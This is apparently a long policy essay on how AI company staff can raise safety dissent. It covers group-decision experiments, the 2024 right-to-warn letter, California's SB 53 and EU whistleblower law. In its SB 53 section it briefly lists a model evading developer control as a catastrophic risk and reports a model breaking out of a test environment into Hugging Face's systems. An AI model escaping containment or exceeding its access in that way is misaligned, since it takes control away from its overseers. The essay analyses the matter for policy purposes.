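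A survey's sponsor can also affect its results. AIWI does not rank companies, so respondents cannot help or hurt their employer's standing by shading their answers. But it wants stronger legal protection for AI staff, and evidence of widespread fear would support its case. A company that surveyed its own employees would benefit from finding little fear, and frightened staff might not believe its promise of anonymity. The NRC's main survey is a better model, because the inspector general commissions it, an outside firm collects the answers, and the firm does not report separately on groups of fewer than ten. An AI company's board could commission a similar survey, invite every employee, and publish the response rate.

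Such a survey could also measure the filing term more directly than the NRC's question about willingness does. It could ask respondents whether, in the past year, they had thought one of the company's risk estimates was seriously wrong and, if so, whether they had objected in writing.

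## Experiments and field studies on dissent and internal reporting

A dissent improves an official risk estimate only if it leads the people who hear it to a better judgment. Psychologists have tested whether dissent does this by giving small groups a problem with a known answer and varying who disagrees. The results are relevant to the last term of the three-factor formula, the chance that an organisation judges a dissent correctly.

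### The hidden-profile task

A dissenter is often most useful when she knows something her colleagues don't. Researchers study this with a "hidden profile", a task in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling what each member alone knows. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to raise an official risk estimate. There are seven reasons to raise it and four to leave it alone, all equally strong.

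| | Reasons to raise it | Reasons to leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana knows | 1 that all three know + 2 of her own = 3 | 4 |
| Ben knows | the same 1 + 2 of his own = 3 | the same 4 |
| Chloe knows | the same 1 + 2 of her own = 3 | the same 4 |
| Together they know | 7 | 4 |

Each reviewer knows of four reasons to leave the estimate alone and three to raise it, so they would vote unanimously, and wrongly, to leave it alone. If they shared everything they knew, they would find seven reasons to raise it and four to leave it alone, and they would raise it.

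*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) uses a simple calculation to explain why discussion may not correct a group's mistaken judgment. If three reviewers each mention a random half of the reasons they know, a reason known to all three has a seven-in-eight chance of coming up, while a reason known to only one has a one-in-two chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the view they already hold.

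In one experiment, groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student body president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When his good points were scattered among the members, only 18 per cent of 38 groups did. Discussion could even increase support for a weaker candidate, which rose from 61 to 75 per cent among students whose information favoured one particular weaker candidate. Seven groups with scattered information did choose the best candidate, but in all seven at least two members had favoured him from the start, so no lone supporter won over the other three.

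### Whether disagreement helps

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the outset. In some groups, they gave half the members information favouring one weaker candidate and half information favouring the other. Only 12 per cent of these groups found the best candidate, compared with 24 per cent of the groups whose information all pointed the same way. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that disagreement helped. The test was indirect because the conflicting information only partly divided members' opinions.

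Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested the idea more directly by asking students to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. They recorded each student's private preference, then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only some of these facts, selected to make the best candidate look worse than the rest.

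| Views before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same weaker candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Surprisingly, the groups in the second row did better than the groups that agreed, even though every member was wrong at the start. They seem to have done so by talking more. Groups with any disagreement discussed the candidates for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, while groups that agreed took 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. One group that agreed named its favourite and finished without mentioning any facts about the candidates. If the same thing happens in organisations, a mistaken dissent can still help reviewers find an error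 that the dissenter had not noticed.

That result is fragile, however, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more of the 28 groups that agreed had found the best candidate. An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers gave a weaker result, in which 5 per cent of groups with a single dissenter succeeded and none of the groups that agreed did.

The advantage of having a member who is right is much larger and better supported, but part of it may come from who those members were. The experimenters could not choose which students would favour the best candidate, and students who saw his merits from partial information may also have been better at judging or arguing. Of the 42 groups with such a member, 16 still chose someone else.

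### Experienced decision-makers

*Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar task with board members of Dutch non-profit organisations instead of students. The 141 participants worked in 47 groups of three. Only about a fifth of the groups chose the best candidate, and the candidate whom most members preferred at the start usually won. The board members were still satisfied with how they had decided.

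Twenty-three groups used a discussion procedure and 24 did not. In some of the groups with a procedure, each member had to argue for one candidate, and in others the group listed pros and cons. Members who used a procedure felt more strongly that they had weighed the arguments properly, but their decisions were no better. With so few groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But Coffeng and colleagues cite a 2015 literature review that found no procedure with a robust effect on decisions in hidden-profile tasks. In an earlier paper, *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that giving each member a candidate to defend brought more facts into the discussion but did not improve decisions.

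A dissent procedure can fail even when people hear the relevant facts, because they may not change their minds. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, concluded that groups fail mainly because they pool too little information, but sometimes fail even when nothing is wrong with the discussion. People who have already formed a preference tend to discount information that contradicts it.

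This offers some support for two features of the differing professional opinion (DPO) procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The dissenter puts information only she has in writing, so reviewers can see it even if no one raises it in a meeting, and the agency tries to choose reviewers who did not help form the disputed position. The groups that always found the best pilot had all the facts before they formed a view. A panel chair could imitate this by asking members to read the whole file before anyone says which side looks right.

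### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

An organisation whose staff are reluctant to object could appoint a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against the favoured view whether or not she believes what she says. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist who doubted that this could replace real disagreement, describes two experiments on it in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

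In the earlier experiment, four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages they read were scripted, so the experimenters controlled what each participant saw. In some groups, the scripts had one member argue for a high sum out of conviction. In others, that member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their own position.

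Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to make the devil's advocate as convincing as possible. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed scripted dissent. In one version, the devil's advocate openly believed the position she argued, and differed from the sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to argue it. Afterwards, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions than those who had faced any kind of devil's advocate. Nemeth suggests that people treat an assigned critic differently because they know they cannot persuade someone who is playing a part.

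Other research has found benefits from using devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that the technique had improved group performance compared with expert advice that involved no conflict. These results are compatible with Nemeth's main finding, since an appointed critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. The studies also measured different things. Nemeth and colleagues counted and rated ideas, and a group can produce many good ideas without choosing the right one.

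The scripts gave both kinds of critic the same arguments, and so also removed what may be the most important practical difference between them. An engineer who objects to a risk estimate may do so because she has seen test data that nobody else has read, while a critic appointed from another department would have to find that data first. An appointed critic is therefore a poor replacement for staff dissent, though a useful addition where nobody is willing to object.

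The NRC lets a manager file a DPO for an employee who wants confidentiality. The manager may not share the view she presents, but the reviewers know that a colleague sincerely holds it. The experiments don't show whether reviewers would treat such a dissent as real or as an exercise. A short experiment with the same kind of script could test this.

### Disagreement in working teams

Studies of whole teams give a less favourable picture of disagreement. Researchers use "task conflict" to mean disagreement about the content and goals of the work, not personal friction. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis of 25 samples found a correlation of −0.23 between task conflict and performance, so teams that disagreed more tended to do somewhat worse, whereas early theorists had hoped they would do better. A 2012 update by de Wit and colleagues, with 95 samples, found almost no correlation (−0.01).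 *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) added later research and again found a negative relationship, though it varied substantially between situations.

These correlations don't show that disagreement makes teams worse, because a failing project may itself cause conflict by giving the team more to argue about. The measure is also much broader than one reasoned objection before a decision, and a team can score high on it by repeating the same argument every week. But the meta-analyses are evidence against the idea that more disagreement is always better. De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefit of differing views before a discussion breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. A written procedure might limit the intensity by letting the two sides argue on paper, although a dissenter who thinks her career is at risk may find it no less tense.

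### The distance from a review panel

None of these experiments tested a panel like the NRC's, and the differences would help a panel in some ways and hurt it in others. The students choosing a pilot received nine euros and a chance to win a music voucher, and most finished within 45 minutes. A DPO panel under the 2023 rules had 75 business days and could consult a national laboratory, so it should be much better at uncovering scattered facts.

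The students who disagreed, however, had advantages that an employee lacks. They risked nothing by speaking, and they belonged to the group that made the decision. Because the experimenters required a unanimous decision, one member could hold out until the others answered her objections. An NRC engineer who files a DPO has no vote on the panel and cannot block its report.

The experimenters also knew the right answer and told the groups that there was one. Stasser and Titus stress that their "best" candidate was only the one the available information favoured. The information available for a risk estimate may be incomplete, so reviewers can pool everything they know and still be wrong about the chance of an accident.

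An agency could run an experiment closer to its own circumstances by planting an error in a practice risk model and giving the model to several panels of engineers. Some panels would also receive a colleague's written dissent, and some would not. Other panels could receive a sound model with a mistaken dissent. The agency would learn how often its reviewers recognise a good objection and how often they accept a bad one.

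### Company hotlines and lawsuits

The best-known field evidence concerns internal reporting systems, such as hotlines, in ordinary companies. Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University obtained records from the systems of more than 900 public companies. The reports covered harassment, theft, accounting, business integrity and workplace safety, but the professors did not see names or the text of the reports. They summarise the study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

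According to *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a paper by NAVEX Global, the hotline provider that supplied the data, the professors measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports per employee, how often managers opened each file, and how much of the form the reporter had filled in. They then compared companies' use with their later lawsuits. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the gap between an average company and one more active than five in six companies.

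| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits. They think that reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sues. They point out that if companies had more reports because of more serious misconduct, they would also have more lawsuits. This is a good answer to the suspicion that a large number of hotline reports is a sign of a bad company.

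The study does not rule out that good management causes both greater hotline use and fewer lawsuits. If a company replaces a bullying chief executive, harassment may fall, so fewer employees sue, and staff may trust the hotline more, so more of them use it. The lawsuits would then have fallen even without the hotline. There is some reason to suspect this, because companies in the study with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. A company with many sites could test whether hotline use reduces lawsuits by promoting its hotline at a randomly chosen half of them and comparing later lawsuits between the two groups.

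NAVEX Global, which sells these systems, overstates the evidence. It tells compliance officers in its paper that "more internal reporting activity is always better", although it also admits that a sudden increase can mean a new wave of misconduct. It says that companies with busier hotlines had fewer reports to an outside regulator, but the professors wrote only that they found no evidence of more. Reporting rates also differ greatly between industries, with 26 reports per 1,000 employees in utilities and fewer than 6 in the computer industry, so a software company with few reports may simply be typical of its industry.

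For technical dissent, the study mainly supports the lesson from the Millstone nuclear plant that a rise in filings is not necessarily bad news. But managers handle a harassment complaint by investigating and stopping the conduct, whereas an objection to a risk model requires them to evaluate an argument, and a company can be good at one and bad at the other. Lawsuits would not reveal this difference, because nobody sues over an accident that has not happened yet, even if the company has underestimated the risk.

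## What the 2024 right-to-warn letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with outsiders as well as with their employer. Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, as did two of the seven who had left. Both DeepMind signatories gave their names, and one of them, Neel Nanda, still worked there. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

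OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements promising not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had refused to sign, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would release former employees from the promise.

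Kokotajlo said in a New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the OpenAI staff who withheld their names feared retaliation. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about, but wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The letter's thirteen signatories are a poor guide to opinion across the industry, though later letters drew far more support. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees across frontier companies signed one such letter as concern about AI's dangers grew, according to Fortune (2026).

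### The case for a right to warn

The signatories wrote that AI companies had unpublished information about what their models could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

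Jacob Hilton, a signatory who had left OpenAI, applied this to the company's safety framework. In *OpenAI #8*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Hilton as calling the framework well drafted but warning that commercial pressure might leave teams too little time to carry it out. If that happened, the public would have no good way to find out, and an employee who noticed could tell only the company.

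Confidentiality agreements can cover everything a company has not published, so an employee may break one by describing an internal discussion, even if it would be of no use to a competitor. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to work at METR, thought these agreements discouraged criticism more than the promises OpenAI had asked of departing staff. She also mentioned researchers' wish to be neutral experts, and the informal power of companies, which could lose interest in working with a critic or make life harder for her colleagues. It is much harder for a company to prove it has stopped using this informal pressure than to cancel a contract.

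Finally, the signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reports that Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, disagreed. He said that about 45 states, including California, have public-policy exceptions that can protect people who warn the authorities even when nobody has broken a law. He thought these exceptions should cover someone with a valid concern about a catastrophe, but an employee deciding whether to speak would be relying on a lawyer's prediction about a new kind of case. Later statutes have addressed part of this problem.

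Some readers thought the letter contained too little about the dangers themselves. *The Open Letter*, a commentary from CASMI, a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for writing about legal agreements instead. In *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton similarly complained that the accompanying New York Times article contained only one specific allegation, though he added that confidentiality agreements might explain why there were so few.

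In that allegation, Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Microsoft denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. In April 2026, after an investigation by The New Yorker, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. For nearly two years, outsiders had only a second-hand account and Microsoft's denial to go on. An independent body with access to both companies' records could probably have settled the question in a few days.

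### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, explained how he expected each to work. He defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. A minority technical judgment would often qualify, because the definition requires an argument but not wrongdoing. He interpreted the principles as covering different kinds of information.

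| Principle | Information | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No bar on criticism | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| 2. Anonymous process | Any confidential information related to the concern | The board, regulators and an independent organisation |
| 3. Open criticism | Confidential information, but not trade secrets or other intellectual property | The same recipients and the public |
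| 4. No retaliation for going public | Any confidential information related to the concern | The public, after other processes have failed |

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce an agreement that prohibits criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This wording covers blocking a critic from selling her equity as well as confiscating it. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so staff depended on sales that the company arranged, and Saunders complained that OpenAI had not ruled out barring critics from these sales. CNBC, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that in at least two sales former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity and current employees up to $10 million.

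Under the second principle, companies would set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders wanted each concern to reach all of them at once, so that the company could not quietly stop it. In his example, it goes to every board member, to someone at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if relevant, and to a technical specialist at a government body without regulatory powers. His example of a bad process was a phone line to a single board member who could tell who was calling. He hoped the independent organisation would have enough standing to announce, without revealing details, that it had received several concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

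It is harder to make a technical argument anonymously than to report misconduct anonymously. Reviewers need to be able to reach the author, a problem the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids by refusing anonymous differing professional opinions (DPOs). An AI company could reduce this problem with a system that lets reviewers send questions to an anonymous author. It would be less able to stop colleagues from working out who wrote an argument when, for example, only three people ran the test behind it.

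The third principle would commit companies to a culture of open criticism. Staff could raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with the recipients in the second principle, provided they appropriately protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders imagined a company that once a month encourages employees to post about problems in their safety work. The company would break the principle if it quietly reprimanded those who posted bad news, and an employee would misuse it by posting complaints about her manager unrelated to the systems she was building.

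The fourth principle was the most contentious. Under it, a company would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until a company had such a process, staff should remain free to go directly to the public.

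Saunders gave an example of the process failing. A company's policy allows 30 days for a reply explaining how it will address a concern. An employee called Eve waits 30 days, hears nothing and talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. This case is easy because the company does not reply. The signatories did not specify whether the process would also have failed if the company had answered on day 29 that its specialists had studied Eve's argument and thought she was wrong. Counting that as a failure would let anyone who lost a technical argument publish confidential material, but otherwise a company could keep every dissenter quiet by sending a polite refusal.

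### How the companies responded

OpenAI did not accept or reject the principles. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She said employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. OpenAI also pointed to regular question sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The signatories were also asking for a way to raise concerns with somebody outside the company, which these channels did not provide.

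A Google spokesman declined to comment to The New York Times, and neither Google nor Anthropic returned requests for comment from the New York Post (2024). Anthropic employee Amanda Askell wrote online that the company had an anonymous hotline for reporting possible breaches of its safety framework. Such a hotline might not suit an employee who thinks the company followed the framework but misjudged the risk.

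Companies made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI had begun to withdraw its departure terms before the letter appeared, although it told some former staff only that it did "not intend to enforce" them. Saunders told TIME that he might still lose access to equity worth millions of dollars for giving an interview. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that in July 2024 a co-founder of Anthropic said the company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

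### Objections to the fourth principle

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in some form but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He argued that disclosing a frontier company's confidential information could be dangerous, whatever the motive, and that the fourth principle would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche". He would have preferred a narrower request for the right to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also argued that whistleblower provisions could expose trade secrets, and have lobbied against laws that include such provisions.

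"Carte blanche" overstates the fourth principle, because the signatories asked staff to use an adequate process first and to reveal no more than necessary. But Achiam was right that the principle could cover trade secrets. The third principle excludes them, while Saunders read the fourth as covering all confidential information related to the concern. Achiam's narrower version also has a weakness. An engineer who thinks her company has underestimated a model's ability to help make a weapon probably bases this on unpublished test results. If she withholds them, she can tell the public only that she is worried, but publishing them might help someone build the weapon. An expert body that can read the results in confidence avoids both problems, so the second principle is the most important one for disputes about risk estimates.

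Achiam also predicted that product teams would lose trust in safety staff who might disclose what they heard in sensitive meetings, and would stop inviting them. Askell replied that colleagues had sought her views on planned launches, knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that people will tolerate an internal critic, but it is weaker evidence about the kind Achiam feared, one who might go to a newspaper. TIME observed that his argument also depended partly on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly, which recent events had called into question.

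By the three-factor formula, the channel in the earlier invented example corrected 12 per cent of serious errors (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5). If the fourth principle doubled the filing rate to 60 per cent but made colleagues so guarded that staff noticed only 40 per cent of errors instead of 80, the channel would still correct 12 per cent (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5), and the company would have lost some of its secrets. Nobody has measured either effect at an AI company. Nuclear plants offer some reassurance about outside reporting, since their workers may take concerns to the NRC and still do safety work there. But the NRC is a regulator that can keep a source's name confidential, so this example supports a right to approach a regulator more than a right to approach the press.

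It is also unclear who decides whether a concern is about risk, or whether a process has failed. Almost any criticism of an AI product could meet Saunders's definition of a risk-related concern. Achiam objected that staff would be acting on their own judgment. Saunders replied that these were principles, not laws, and that companies and lawmakers would have to work out the details. He thought it should still be possible to tell whether a company was broadly respecting them. That may be enough for a public pledge, but an employee about to risk her job needs to know in advance whether the principles cover her case.

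Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He thought employees should break the rules in an extreme case and accept the consequences, though he found it highly reasonable to ask that companies not sue or blacklist them. Expecting employees to accept the consequences would deter frivolous leaks, but it would also deter people with mortgages more than people with savings, even though their finances have little to do with whether they are right about a model.

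### The letter and the differing professional opinion

The letter wanted concerns to reach a much wider range of people than the NRC's procedure for differing professional opinions (DPOs) does, but it was much vaguer than that procedure about what those people should do with them.

| | DPO under the 2023 directive | Right-to-warn letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file? | Employees and contractors, by name or through a manager | Current and former employees, anonymously |
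| Who reviews? | A panel, normally of three, chosen as far as possible from people outside the dispute | The board, regulators and an independent organisation receive the concern, but nobody has to review it |
| Who decides? | The head of the office responsible for the disputed position, or a deputy | Not specified |
| What goes on record? | A case file with a reasoned written decision, which the agency may publish | No record or written answer required |
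| Is there an appeal? | Yes, for employees | No, but staff may go public if the process fails |

In POGO's terms, the signatories wanted a reporting mechanism, whereas the DPO is a resolution mechanism. Saunders came closest to proposing a duty to answer with his 30-day reply, which appears only in his commentary. In that reply, the company would explain how it will address the concern, but it would not have to say whether the argument is correct.

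Distrust of companies explains much of the difference. The signatories wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were sufficient, and Saunders called trust "a poor way to relate to any corporation". Someone with that view would see a panel that advises the executive whose estimate is in dispute as another way for the company to judge itself. The nuclear record gives this view some support. Millstone's owner was slow to act on an engineer's warning about its fuel pool, and dissenters almost never won on appeal even at the NRC, which does not sell electricity.

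*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), submitted to the US Senate that September, also fits this reading. Saunders said he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer believed it would make responsible decisions about very powerful AI on its own. He feared that it would miss dangerous capabilities in future models because it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He asked for a clear point of contact, legal protection for whistleblowers, an independent oversight organisation, and outside testing before and after a model's release, with the results shared, rather than a better internal review. Outside testing would let the public compare a company's risk estimate with another, which an employee's warning alone cannot do.

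Even so, distrust of the company is a poor reason to leave out the written answer. After the Palo Verde dissents, Lochbaum could use the DPO panel's findings to criticise the agency because the panel had to write them down. People who expect a company to dismiss a sound argument should want its reasons in writing so that a specialist can test them.

A company could combine the two designs by answering each technical dissent in writing and sending both the dissent and its answer to the independent organisation. If that organisation could also rule on whether the answer addressed the argument, Eve would know before calling a reporter whether the process had failed.

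## Laws on safety reporting by AI company staff

California's SB 53, which passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, partly addresses the right-to-warn signatories' complaint that whistleblower law mainly covers illegal acts. It lets some employees of frontier AI companies report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule, and it requires the largest companies to give them an anonymous way to do so.

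### What employees can report under SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or use a policy or contract to prevent those reports. A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. This clearly covers a researcher who tests models for biological danger, but not a programmer who builds the company's payment system, even if he notices a flaw in the researcher's results.

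The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her report shows either a danger or a violation. The danger must be a "specific and substantial" one to public health or safety, and it must result from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

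- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Only breaches of SB 53's own transparency rules count as violations. These rules require companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, and they forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

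The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She is not protected if she tells a newspaper.

AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) described a July 2025 version of the bill with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or injuries. Legislators later widened the bill by lowering the threshold to more than 50. Late amendments then narrowed it by removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that critics had sought stronger safeguards. "Illusion" fairly describes the protection the new provisions give contractors who test models for danger, but not what they give employees doing the same work.

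### The anonymous route and the remedies

Companies above the $500 million threshold must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, a lower standard than the reasonable cause she needs for protection from retaliation. The company must update her every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

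This meets much of the right-to-warn signatories' second principle, since anonymous concerns now reach the board. But no independent organisation receives them, and employees who want a regulator to know must contact one themselves.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in how the company treated her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. This would help someone in the position of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff whose ratings fell after they filed non-concurrences. If she showed that her filing contributed to the lower rating, any serious doubt about her employer's other reasons for it would count against the employer.

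A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. In deciding, it must consider the chilling effect on the employee's colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay the employee's lawyers. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules, but it sets no separate fine for retaliation or for failing to provide the anonymous process.

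From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the staff reports the office has reviewed, without identifying anyone. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will not be able to compare an employee's argument with the company's answer the way Lochbaum did with the Palo Verde file.

### A researcher who sees no broken rule

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone will carry out a mass-casualty attack with the model's help. She thinks the tests failed to draw out the model's full abilities and that the figure should be 1 in 500. (Both numbers are invented.) Her managers have followed the company's framework and disagree with her in good faith.

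She is a covered employee, and biological weapons are on the law's list, but her concern might not count as a "specific and substantial danger". A judge might well accept that a 1 in 500 chance of a mass killing is substantial. If she put the risk at 1 in 5,000, she would still be saying that the company had underestimated it by half, but her claim to protection would be much weaker. If she argued only that the analysis did not support the company's figure, as METR did about Anthropic's February 2026 report, she would not be alleging a danger.

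Suppose an employee disagrees with her company's test methods and thinks its published risk estimate is wrong, but believes her managers acted honestly and reasonably. She could also try reporting the estimate as a violation of the rule against misleading statements, but the rule excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The law would therefore give her a reason to accuse her managers of being dishonest or unreasonable, which she doesn't believe.

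If she uses the anonymous process anyway, the company could tell her after a month that it had reviewed her concern and planned no action. That would be enough, because SB 53 only requires the update to cover the status of the investigation and the actions taken. The law does not require the company to find a reviewer who had no part in the estimate, explain what is wrong with her argument, or offer an appeal. The directors would see her report, but if she filed it just after a quarterly briefing, that might take three months, and the model could already be on sale by then.

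The size threshold can also exclude accurate warnings about smaller incidents. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ask whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. Under SB 53's danger ground, correctly predicting the break-out would not have been enough. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to fear an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

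### How much existing law already covered

Before California passed SB 53, the governor asked a group of experts for advice. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed that many whistleblower laws protect only reports of law-breaking. A company could release a model without following its own safety policy and break no law. They suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports about risk, and noted that covering contractors would increase accountability but also cost companies more.

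Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had criticised an earlier version for leaving out section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. That section already protected public and private employees who reported a violation of any federal, state or local law to the government or inside their company. A new AI law that covered only violations would therefore be largely redundant. They wanted the new law to also protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, and the state to set up an office or hotline able to handle such reports.

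The two sides disagreed more about what the law already did than about what it should do. Section 1102.5 is a written rule, so an employee can rely on it with more confidence than on the public-policy exceptions that the lawyer Stephen Kohn pointed to in 2024. However, it covers only reports of legal violations.

SB 53 has since made the older section 1102.5 more useful, because a large developer that ignores its published framework now breaks state law. Any of its California employees, including the payment programmer, can report this under that section. Bullock and Arnold had warned that if the law protected only reports that a company had broken its own policies, companies would have a reason to write weaker ones. California reduced that incentive by also protecting reports of danger, but some of it remains because the Attorney General can seek fines from a company that breaks its framework.

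Sayidali and colleagues write that states generally protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception, but Bullock and Arnold quote an Illinois statute that also covers substantial and specific dangers. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law signed in December 2025, contains no whistleblower protections, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. That law covers dangers to public health and safety in any industry and has no threshold of 50 casualties.

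### Protection in the European Union

The European Union protects staff through its 2019 Whistleblower Directive. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to anyone who reports an infringement of the Act. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Act also gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces rules on products.

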